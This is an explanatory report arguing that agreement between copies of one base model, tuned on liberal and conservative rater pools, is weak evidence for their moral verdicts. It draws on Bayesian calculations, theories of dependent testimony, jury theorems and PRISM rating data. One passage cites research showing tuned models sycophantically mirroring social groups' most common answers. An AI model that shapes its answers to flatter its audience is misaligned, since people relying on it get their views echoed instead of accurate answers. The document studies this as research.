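# Shared pretraining as a confound when comparing models tuned on different rater pools

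## What the comparison is and why a shared base model matters

A language model is a program that answers or continues text, and its behaviour depends partly on how people recruited by its developers rate its answers. To find out how much the choice of raters matters, researchers can make two copies of one model, tune one on ratings from liberals and the other on ratings from conservatives, and ask both the same moral questions. Each copy then gives a moral verdict, which is a model's answer to whether an act or policy is right, wrong or permissible. Suppose both copies say it is wrong for a landlord to open a tenant's letters. The copies were the same model until the tuning, so they may agree because of what they already had in common. Their agreement does not by itself show that the verdict is independent of the raters, or that it is true.

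Researchers have run experiments of this kind, though the closest ones did not test the models' moral verdicts. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tuned pairs of copies of three open models on simulated ratings. The simulated raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy in each pair, and the reverse for the other. The researchers then compared the copies' answers to opinion-survey questions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 real participants in the United States and Germany rate answers written by a model. They tuned separate copies on the ratings from liberal and conservative participants, among other splits, and measured how toxic and how emotionally aware the copies' answers were.

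### Where a model's answers come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next token more probable. Nobody labels acts as right or wrong at this stage, but the text is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, and a model has to learn a good deal about which acts people condemn to predict such text well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers could identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, which suggests that moral distinctions can arise from the statistics of text without explicit moral teaching. The same review lists signs that these distinctions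 are brittle, including gaps between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgments of concrete cases.

Post-training is all training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether the effects of pretraining text survive later training, used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, 150,000 of them safety examples. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values in models' answers throughout post-training and found that SFT did the most to set them.

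Preference tuning normally follows. It trains the model on people's choices or ratings among answers, so no one has to write an ideal answer. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains that the frozen copy is used because the aim is a model that earns high marks and still stays close to its original behaviour. DPO therefore pulls the model towards its starting point, and a setting in its formula controls how strongly.

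The other main route uses a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts raters will like them. Developers train the reward model on the raters' choices, have the language model produce answers, and reinforce the answers that score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that developers typically build a reward model from a language model. Pretraining can therefore affect the comparison through both the model that produces the answers and the model that scores them.

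The base model is the model a study starts from, before tuning it on raters' feedback. It may be purely pretrained, or its developer may already have tuned it to follow instructions. The difference matters when comparing models on moral questions, because an instruction-tuned base model already reflects someone's decisions about what a good answer looks like.

A rater pool is the group of people whose feedback researchers use to tune one copy of the base model. The pool supplies only a ranking of texts that models produced, which is less than a phrase like "tuned on conservative raters" suggests. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, opened conversations on topics they chose, and rated up to four answers from different models,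 out of 21 in total, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating links to a participant's profile, so researchers can later assemble pools by country, age or religion. A low rating may mean that the participant rejects the moral view in the answer, dislikes its tone, or has spotted a factual error. Preference data is also scarce compared with pretraining data. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 ratings for each quality they measured, and Christian and colleagues say that pretraining data generally exceeds preference data by many orders of magnitude.

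### The argument from stable verdicts

Researchers might look to agreement for evidence mostly because they have no set of correct answers to moral questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog writes that the biggest part of the challenge of getting good philosophy from AI systems is that the answers are generally unverifiable. According to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in a *Nature* paper that current testing methods fall short of proving moral competence in AI models. Agreement among copies of a model tuned on different raters looks like a way round the difficulty, since a researcher can observe it without knowing the right answer.

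Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If a model's verdicts only reflected its raters, copies tuned on different raters would give different verdicts.
2. The copies give the same verdict.
3. So the verdict reflects something other than the raters.
4. The best candidate for that something is the correctness of the verdict.

Step 1 needs an amendment, because different raters should produce different verdicts only where they disagree about the act, and few people in either political camp would defend the landlord. If the researchers instead pick an act on which the pools do disagree, and tune hard enough to pass the disagreement on to the copies if anything can, then step 3 follows. Step 4 still doesn't follow, because two copies of a model could have things in common other than correctness.

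The Effective Altruism Forum post *could we find evidence for moral realism* makes a wider version of the argument. It argues that if minds with very different architectures converged on the same moral intuitions, this would be some evidence for those intuitions and for the existence of a moral truth. The post acknowledges that humans and AI systems might agree only because the AI systems learned from human data, but replies that convergence can shift one's confidence without proving anything. That seems a fair reply for very different minds, whose agreement nobody could have predicted. It offers little help with two copies of one model, because anyone who had seen the base model's verdict on the landlord would have predicted the copies' verdicts.

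A commenter on the post also suggested that the content of the AI systems' reasoning would be better evidence than their agreement, which would add little. That may well be right, but a comparison of verdicts does not include the systems' reasoning.

### Two newspapers and one agency report

A confound here is a common influence on two things that makes them look connected for a reason the observer has not considered. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper both take their report of a bridge collapse from the same news agency, and both say that eleven people died. There was only one count of the dead, so any mistake in it would appear in both papers. A reader who doesn't know about the shared source may feel doubly sure of the number because the two papers seldom agree. The editors' political differences are real and may well show in the headlines and leader columns, but they had no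 effect on the number.

The base model plays the same role as the agency. Before tuning, the copies gave identical verdicts because they were identical. If neither set of ratings changed the verdict on the landlord, the copies still agree after tuning, even if they phrase it differently.

Agreement of this sort is easy to produce. Törnberg and colleagues tested their copies on 160 new survey questions, chosen because Democrats and Republicans answered them very differently. The paired copies of one model, Mistral-7B, gave different answers on 12.1% of the questions and the same answer on nearly 88%. Both parties may have favoured the same option on some of those questions, and the feedback did push the copies apart in the expected political direction. Still, the copies' agreement is not evidence that their shared answers are the correct opinions on public policy.

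When questions have an answer key, researchers can measure how often related models agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Two large models from Meta's Llama family, one for text and one that also handles images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is consistent with Meta having built the image model on a closely related text model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to panels of models that judge other models' answers. If eight of ten judges prefer one answer, and three of those eight share a blind spot, their votes are weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be.

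The closest evidence on specifically moral questions comes from *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024), which put five questions to each of 39 models in 161 rounds. One asked whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another whether to accept some risk to a few people if that saves many. Seven models answered more consistently than 95% of the sets of random choices that Seror simulated, though not perfectly consistently. Seror found that these seven shared a core of moral preferences but also differed measurably. Seror does not interpret this core as a moral faculty, because the models may have inherited it from regularities in their training data. That explanation is much more plausible for copies of a single model, which share all their pretraining, than for these seven, which came from several companies.

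### Tracking, mirroring and inheritance

This report distinguishes three explanations for a copy's verdict. In tracking, the copy gives a verdict because it is correct, regardless of who did the rating. In mirroring, the copy gives a verdict because its own rater pool would approve of it. In inheritance, the copy gives a verdict because the base model gave it before tuning.

All three explanations fit the landlord case. The copies may condemn him because opening other people's letters is wrong, because liberals and conservatives both disapprove of it, or because the base model already condemned him before tuning. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to choose an act on which the pools disagree or start from a base model that tends to give the opposite verdict.

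| Explanation | The pools disagree about the act | The pools disagree, and the base model starts from the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Both copies give the correct verdict | Both copies still give the correct verdict |
| Mirroring | The copies split, each with its own pool | The copies split in the same way |
| Inheritance | Both copies repeat the base model's verdict | Both copies repeat the new base model's verdict |

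These are pure cases, and a real copy may mirror its raters on one question and inherit its answer to the next from the base model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) shows that mirroring happens. It used DPO to fit four models to particular social groups. For every group tested, tuning moved the models' answers, averaged over the four, closer to the group's most common answers. That result concerns groups' most common answers to held-out questions, so it does not settle whether tuning changes moral verdicts in the same way.

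A verdict that two tuned models inherit from their shared base model may still be correct, because the base model may have formed a sound judgment during pretraining. But the case for the verdict then has to rest on the base model. The second tuned model repeats the first one's verdict, and how much that repetition adds is a question of probability.

### What else the copies share

Besides sharing pretraining text, the copies start with the same parameters and often keep nearly all of them. Both Törnberg and colleagues and Ali and colleagues tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After such tuning, the liberal and conservative copies still share all the original parameters and differ only in the added ones.

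The models also share an architecture (the arrangement of their layers) and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Neither seems likely to determine a verdict on its own. But the regression in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* links a common base architecture, a common developer and similar size with more agreement on wrong answers. A researcher who swaps in a second model with the same architecture may therefore have changed less than it appears.

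SFT data are more likely to carry moral content. If the base model is instruction-tuned, both copies have learned from the same example answers, and *Value Drifts* reports that the values SFT establishes persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* used the opposite design, in which four model variants were trained on text that portrayed AI differently and then went through identical SFT and DPO. The variants that had seen favourable accounts of AI remained better aligned than the baselines. The study measured alignment, roughly whether a model behaves safely and as intended, rather than moral verdicts, but it shows that identical post-training need not erase a difference in pretraining. This gives some reason to doubt that different post-training will erase what two copies have in common.

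The models may also share a judge. Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the answers of all their tuned copies, and found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts. If such a judge cannot detect some difference between two copies, the copies will look more alike than they are.

The copies also often learn from the same written answers. Törnberg and colleagues had each base model write eight candidate answers to every training question, each choosing one of the survey's options, and trained both copies in a pair on that set. An option missing from all eight could not become either party's preferred answer. In Ali and colleagues' study, a single model wrote everything the participants rated. The team chose a model without safety filtering so that raters would see a broad range of problematic answers, and drew all participants' material from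 the same set so that differences in the ratings would come from the people rather than the texts. This is sound practice for comparing raters, but it limits what they can teach a model. If every candidate answer about the landlord condemns him, liberals and conservatives can reward only the condemnation they think is better written, and both copies will go on condemning him.

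## How much agreement is worth when models share a base

Evidence supports an explanation only to the extent that the evidence was more probable under that explanation than under its rivals. To update with Bayes' theorem, we multiply each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescale the products so that they add up to one.

Suppose liberals and conservatives disagree about an act, and a researcher who has no idea why the two copies answer as they do gives tracking, mirroring and inheritance a probability of 1/3 each. Copies that track the correct verdict should usually agree, but either may make a mistake, so the researcher puts their probability of agreement at 0.9. The researcher also uses 0.9 for copies that inherit their verdict, but 0.2 for copies that mirror their raters, because those should mostly disagree. If the copies agree,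 multiplying each initial probability by the matching probability of agreement gives 0.30 for tracking, 0.067 for mirroring and 0.30 for inheritance. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45.

Agreement between the models is strong evidence against mirroring. It also makes tracking more probable, and a paper could correctly report that. But it raises the probability of inheritance by the same factor, so the odds between tracking and inheritance don't change. This holds whatever the starting probabilities were. A researcher who thought inheritance eight times as probable as tracking before the experiment should still think so afterwards. Adding more rater pools that disagree with each other pushes the probability of mirroring almost to zero, but it doesn't change those odds either. If tracking and inheritance started out equally probable, each approaches a probability of one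 half.

Even the result against mirroring depends on the pools' disagreement. For the landlord, whom both pools condemn, all three explanations stay at 1/3.

### Four models, or one model four times

A researcher may care more about whether the act is wrong than about why the copies agree. Suppose four tuned models all condemn the act, and each model condemns 80% of wrong acts and 40% of acceptable ones (these rates are only illustrative). Each model is then twice as likely to condemn a wrong act as an acceptable one. This likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Starting from even odds, one model's condemnation raises the probability that the act is wrong to two thirds.

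If the four models err independently, all four condemn a wrong act with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 and an acceptable one with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the likelihood ratio is 16.

Now let c be the probability that tuning left the base model's verdict alone, so that all four models repeat it, and suppose that the base model is exactly as reliable as each of the four. With probability 1 − c they judge independently, as before. Then:

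P(all four condemn, if the act is wrong) = c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8⁴

P(all four condemn, if the act is acceptable) = c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4⁴

The likelihood ratio is the upper line divided by the lower. For n models that each condemn wrong acts with probability a and acceptable acts with probability b, it is [ca + (1 − c)aⁿ] / [cb + (1 − c)bⁿ].

| c | Likelihood ratio for four agreeing models | Probability that the act is wrong, from even odds |
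|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

A one-in-ten chance that the four verdicts have a common origin cuts the ratio by more than half. Four independent models rarely all condemn the same acceptable act, but one inherited mistake makes all four condemn it. At c = 0.1, inherited mistakes account for 0.040 of the 0.063 probability that all four condemn an acceptable act.

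With c at 0.1, the ratio rises to 7.6 for five agreeing models, then falls to 4.4 for ten and 2.3 for twenty. The extra agreement weakens the case because it also makes a common source more likely. Twenty independent models of this quality would all condemn a wrong act only about 1% of the time, so anyone who sees twenty condemnations in a row should suspect that the models share a source. Even four condemnations should raise the probability of a common source to 0.73 for someone who began with c at 0.5 and even odds that the act was wrong.

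### The effective number of witnesses

Statisticians often express a discount of this kind as an effective number of independent observations. Score each verdict 1 for a condemnation and 0 otherwise, and let r be the correlation between any two models' scores. If one score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. When the scores are correlated, each one also moves with the n − 1 others, and the variance of the average becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent models would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

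m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four models are worth 3.1 independent ones at r = 0.1, 1.6 at r = 0.5 and 1.1 at r = 0.9. As the number of models, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent models, m, approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of models is worth more than two independent ones.

In the four-model example r equals c, so we can check whether the effective number of models predicts the true ratios. If 3.1, 1.6 and 1.1 independent models each contributed a factor of 2, the ratios would be about 8.4, 3.0 and 2.1, near the true 7.1, 2.8 and 2.1. The shortcut fails for twenty models at r = 0.1, where the effective number of 6.9 implies a ratio of about 120 and the true ratio is 2.3. The formula describes the spread of an average, which is hardly affected by a small chance that all the models are wrong together. It is a reasonable guide to how much a sample of copies is worth for estimating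 an average, but it should not be used to convert unanimity into odds.

The correlation r is also different from the rate at which models agree. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if neither knows of the other. The relevant correlation is between the models' verdicts on wrong acts alone, and on acceptable acts alone. Two independent models that each condemn 80% of wrong acts will agree on 68% of those acts. If two models with the same 80% rate agreed on 90%, r would be about 0.69. Researchers need to know which acts are wrong to calculate this, and there is no agreed list for moral questions. They can get a rough idea from questions with an answer key, but they can only guess whether a correlation measured there carries over to moral verdicts.

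### Followers who copy and followers who check

Philosophers have studied this problem in human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more of the other experts support. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when another person repeats it uncritically.

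Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two believers into two factors. Let X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The ratio for their joint belief equals

When models X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, their agreement multiplies the odds of H by the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, with both probabilities conditional on X believing H. If a shared base makes Y about equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the second ratio is close to 1 and Y's agreement adds little evidence.

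The left-hand factor measures how strongly X's belief alone supports H. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the right-hand factor is 1/1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector of X.

Goldman's argument applies with the base model as X and a tuned copy as Y. Törnberg and colleagues' copies sometimes departed from the base, but by this argument, departures alone don't show that a copy judges independently when it agrees. A copy that rejects one in eight of the base's verdicts at random is still a non-discriminating reflector. A copy's agreement adds evidence only if the copy is more likely to reject the base's wrong verdicts than its right ones.

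Goldman describes two ways in which a second believer can meet this standard. Y may form the belief without relying on X, as when both witnessed the same event. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. A tuned copy always relies on its base model, because tuning starts from that model's parameters. It can therefore add evidence only if something in the tuning works as a check.

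Goldman also considers the philosopher John Pollock's proposal that we may treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman rejects it because people in the same field have so often learned from a common third party. Copies of one model are known to share a source, so the sensible default is to treat them as dependent.

Coady and Jennifer Lackey both dispute Goldman's argument. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that dependent opinions often do add support, because people can depend on a source and still use their judgment. Barnett sets out her argument and then answers it.

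Barnett imagines a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer for mistakes, or at least asked himself whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement seems to make her answer more credible. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If Chad copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his opinion is worthless but attributes this to his irrationality, which would make a separate rule about dependence unnecessary.

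Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Millions of people who have never met have separately learned the same method for telling the sex of a chick, which is 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Their unanimous verdict on one chick is worth no more than a single person's, since anyone who knew the method would have known in advance that they would agree. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already in hand.

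On this account, Chad's checking matters only if it could have changed the answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so confidence in her answer alone should be 0.83. If Chad copies her answer and always keeps it, the confidence stays at 0.83, however long he checks it. If he works independently and is as good as Beth, their agreement raises it to 0.96. Barnett also describes a Chad who corrects half of Beth's mistakes. If he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, their agreement raises the confidence to 0.91.

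In Lackey's other case, Chad copies Beth's answer only because he has judged her reliable. This case is closer to tuning than it looks. Barnett grants that Chad's favourable judgment is a reason to trust Beth's answer, but it would be just as good a reason if Chad had then fallen ill and missed the exam. In a tuning experiment, the raters do the judging. If conservative raters give high marks to an answer that condemns something most conservatives accept, those marks are evidence for the answer, and they would be the same evidence if nobody had then trained a copy of the model on them.

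A tuned copy can extend the ratings to acts that nobody rated. Researchers may learn something new from its verdict on such an act, because tuning combines the base model's existing tendencies with thousands of ratings in a way they can't work out by hand. They learn what those tendencies and ratings produce together. Whether they also learn something about the act depends on Goldman's right-hand factor.

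Barnett adds that one source may depend on another for some opinions and not for others. In his example, Chad might copy Beth's answer wherever she has noted that she is 90% confident, and work out the rest himself. Something similar is likely with tuned models. Every copy may keep the verdicts that the base model strongly favours, while tuning decides the close ones. If so, a single value of c for the whole questionnaire will be too low for some verdicts and too high for others.

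### Juries that have all seen the same evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* begins with the theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors err independently, then the majority's probability of being right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. Someone who applied the theorem to tuned models without checking its assumptions would conclude that a laboratory could become almost certain of a moral judgment by training more copies.

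Later theorists replaced Condorcet's independence with weaker assumptions. Krishna Ladha's 1992 work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, represents influence among jurors as correlations between pairs of them. Ladha's 1995 work is one of the results in which more independence gives better majority decisions. In another classic model, closely related to the calculation with c above, every other juror copies an opinion leader with some probability. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, proves for one class of juries that positive correlation makes the jury less competent, and that adding jurors can make it worse until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more helps.

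Pairwise correlations measure how much jurors' opinions vary together but don't explain why. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, examine the causes. Jurors who never speak to one another can still have correlated opinions because they heard the same witnesses or sat in the same hot room. Condorcet's usual theorem requires opinions to be independent once the true answer is fixed, which normally holds only if the truth is their only common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore fix the other common causes as well. This makes independence much easier to defend but competence harder to assume, because the shared evidence that is now fixed may be misleading, in which case every juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, had already argued that no single notion of probability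 justifies both of Condorcet's premises together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove, under their own premises, that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy, not 100%. A problem is easy if each juror has some probability p above one half of getting it right, and hard if that probability is 1 − p. Say that 80% of moral questions are easy for copies of a certain base model, with p = 0.9, and 20% are hard. One copy is right 74% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of a million 80%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on the hard questions.

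In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove a similar limit. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. They add that, depending on how strict the standard of reasonable doubt is, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt.

The shared-evidence jury fits tuned copies best of these accounts. The guru and his followers are a good picture of each copy's relation to the base, but a slightly misleading one of the relation between copies, because no copy influences another. Once the base model is fixed, the copies differ only through their feedback and chance in training. If anything, the jury model overstates the copies' independence. Human jurors who hear the same witness bring different minds to the testimony, whereas two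 copies have learned from the same text and also process a question with nearly the same parameters. This makes them more like Barnett's chick sexers, who share a method. Lackey's critical follower has an obvious counterpart only in the raters, not in the copy itself.

Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. A voter who was usually wrong on yes-or-no questions would notice and could start reversing every opinion. The argument is plausible for weather forecasters, who find out whether their forecasts were right. Moral verdicts don't get that kind of feedback, so neither a model nor its developers would know to reverse them.

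### If the pretraining text contains moral knowledge

A defender of the agreeing copies can object that inheritance is not a defect. Pretraining text contains an enormous amount of human moral thought, including philosophy, scripture, court judgments, novels, advice columns, and arguments between people with every motive to find flaws in each other's positions. A model that learned to predict all this may have absorbed the views that survive such argument. Its verdict on the landlord would then summarise the judgment of a very large number of people, and copies that inherited it would inherit something valuable. On this view the contrast between tracking and inheritance is partly false, since the base model may have done the tracking before any rater was involved.

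A shared base model can still provide strong evidence if it is accurate. Suppose it condemns 95% of wrong acts and only 5% of acceptable ones. Its condemnation of an act then has a likelihood ratio of 19, higher than the combined ratio for the four independent models, and raises the probability that the act is wrong from 50% to 95%. Someone with good grounds for those figures should take the verdict seriously. But if four copies all repeat that verdict, their agreement also has a likelihood ratio of 19, so the rater pools, the tuning and the comparison have added no evidence beyond the base model's original answer.

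The figures may be too high. Pretraining text comes from a crowd that includes people who follow gurus and spread rumours, and a sentence that ten thousand people repeat without thinking shapes the model more than a careful argument that appears once. Text from a society that held slaves, for example, would contain many defences of slavery. The gaps between models' stated principles and their verdicts on cases are also hard to reconcile with a base model that has simply absorbed moral knowledge.

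The calculation and the jury theorems both assume that there is a fact about whether an act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the existence and nature of such facts controversial, but notes that jury theorems do not need moral realism. A standard that a society has constructed is enough, provided it existed before the vote. Someone who thinks of morality this way has more reason to trust the base model, because it learned from text in which a society records its standards. But when the rater pools disagree, it may be unclear whose standard counts.

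Evidence for trusting the base model has to come from tests of the base model. A researcher could change the landlord case so that the tenant has asked the landlord to open the letters, and then change only the tenant's name. If the model's verdict changes with the permission but not with the name, it is at least responding to something morally relevant. This test requires no rater pools, and agreement among any number of models tuned from the same base would not replace it.

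### When another copy adds evidence

A copy's agreement on a verdict is informative when its raters disfavored that verdict and could have changed it. They could have done so only if they saw answers that contradicted the verdict and the tuning was strong enough for their preference to take effect. If the raters liked the verdict anyway, or the tuning was weak, the copy would predictably repeat its base.

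In the calculation that opened this section, agreement was equally probable under inheritance and tracking. Suppose now we know that tuning of the strength used overturns half of the inherited verdicts that raters oppose. The probability of agreement under inheritance then falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With the other figures unchanged, the probabilities of the three explanations become 0.58 for tracking, 0.13 for mirroring and 0.29 for inheritance. Tracking is now twice as probable as inheritance, a difference that no amount of agreement could have produced under the earlier figures.

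Everything then depends on the figure of one half. A researcher might obtain it by measuring how the same tuning changes other verdicts, which have to be about as firm in the base model as the moral one. If they were weaker, the moral verdict's survival may show only that the pretraining text repeats it more often, which could be true even if the verdict is mistaken.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence when the rater pools are opposed. Barnett describes two people with complementary skills, each right five times in six, who hardly ever make the same mistake. When they agree, they deserve more confidence than two independent people would. Liberal and conservative raters might be similar if each group catches errors that the other misses. The tuned copies benefit only if they learn the raters' corrections, because an error in the base model that neither group's tuning can change will still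 appear in both copies.

Verdicts must also survive opposing raters more often when they are right, or their survival adds no evidence. Suppose the base model condemns an act, with the original likelihood ratio of 2, and a copy still condemns it after being tuned on raters who defended it. If such condemnations survive 60% of the time when the act is wrong and 30% when it is acceptable, the copy contributes another factor of 2, and the pair provide as much evidence as two independent models. If they survive 60% of the time in both cases, the copy contributes nothing, however hard its raters pushed. The two rates could differ if, for instance, raters who defend an act still give good marks to a condemnation whose argument they cannot answer. Measuring these rates for moral verdicts would require an answer key, which is missing. Factual questions have one, so researchers could tune copies on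 raters who share a popular misconception and count how many of the base model's true and false answers survive.

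## Choosing raters, prompts and answers so that the pools can teach different things

Raters' feedback must favour a different verdict to overturn the one that a copy of the pretrained model inherited. For example, many liberals and conservatives disagree about whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient die at the patient's request. But DPO trains each copy only on which answer its raters preferred in each pair. If the two pools preferred the same answer in 97 of 100 pairs, the copies train on 97 identical examples and three reversed ones. They will very probably give the same verdict on assisted dying, and that agreement doesn't show whether raters can change such a verdict. Feedback can be this similar because people who vote differently often want the same things from a chatbot, or because both answers in a pair take the same side.

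### How rankings in PRISM depend on the raters

The PRISM dataset links ratings to rater profiles, which makes it a good place to work through these choices. Of its 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for two conversations of each of three types. In the 3,113 unguided conversations, participants could raise anything. The 2,460 values-guided conversations had to concern something important to the participant, and the 2,438 controversy-guided ones something on which people in the participant's own community, culture or country would disagree.

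Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, and the ranking changed with the raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. The open model Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

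Some of the differences between groups could therefore come from what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues give an example: if men asked about aliens more often and one model was poor on that topic, men would seem to dislike that model. To reduce the problem, they based the rankings on participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. Topics can still differ within a type, and the controversy instruction encourages this, since people in different countries argue about different things. The researchers found clusters of near-identical prompts about gun laws that came only from participants in the United States, and clusters about Scottish independence that came only from participants in the United Kingdom.

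Nobody has measured how much of the change in rankings is due to topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. In a related experiment, where subgroups chose the best model for everyone, the researchers warn that they cannot separate the effects of different preferences from those of different conversations. Anyone who tunes models on PRISM subgroups, as some researchers have, faces the same problem.

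A cleaner comparison holds the conversation fixed. In 40 cases, different participants happened to type the same prompt and receive the same answer. On a scale from 1 to 100, their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. When three people asked whether God exists and a model answered "yes", one gave it 71 and the others 17 each. When one participant received identical answers from two models, the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average. That probably understates how much one person's ratings vary, because the participant usually saw the identical answers together. The 40 cases are also few, and many are greetings. Still, people evidently rate the same text differently. These differences matter for tuning only if they correspond to the division between the pools. Otherwise, they largely cancel out when researchers combine the ratings, and models learn the same thing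 from both pools.

Small pools can also seem to disagree when they don't. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, and the results varied so much that almost any of the top ten models might have come first. A researcher can check for this by splitting the liberal pool into random halves. If the halves differ as much as liberals differ from conservatives, the political division explains none of the disagreement.

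### Where to divide the raters

Raters are easy to divide by country, but the resulting pools differ in language, local topics and use of the rating scale as well as in moral views. Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether someone who consistently gives low scores is a harsh marker or comes from a community that the models serve badly. Their participants were also all English-speaking crowdworkers, who may be more alike than the populations of their countries.

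Preferences among answers may not differ much by country. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and the answers differed in the values they expressed. Preferences varied widely within each country but little between countries. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were not political, so moral questions might separate the countries more.

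Splitting raters by politics comes closer to the moral disagreement, but party goes together with age, religion and place. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models in conversations on topics the participants chose. They estimated the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so that they would not mistake a difference between generations for one between parties. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If the conservative raters are older than the liberal ones, the copy of the model tuned on conservative ratings may mostly learn what older people like. Matching the pools on age would prevent that. Researchers can't split PRISM's raters by politics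 directly, because its background questions cover age, religion and much else but not party.

Some evidence supports dividing raters by religion. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, reanalysed PRISM and found that what participants said they wanted from a model differed most by religion, location and ethnicity. The largest differences concerned values, creativity, safety and diversity. In a worldwide sample, however, religion is hard to separate from region and ethnicity. The survey also asked how important it is that a model fits the participant's values, not what those values are, so a Catholic and an atheist who disagree about the doctor can both answer that it is very important.

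Raters' stated values are more useful for choosing pools if they bear on the act being judged. PRISM's participants also described their core beliefs in a few sentences, which a researcher could sort by hand. But the common themes were honesty, hard work and empathy, which would do little to separate supporters of assisted dying from opponents.

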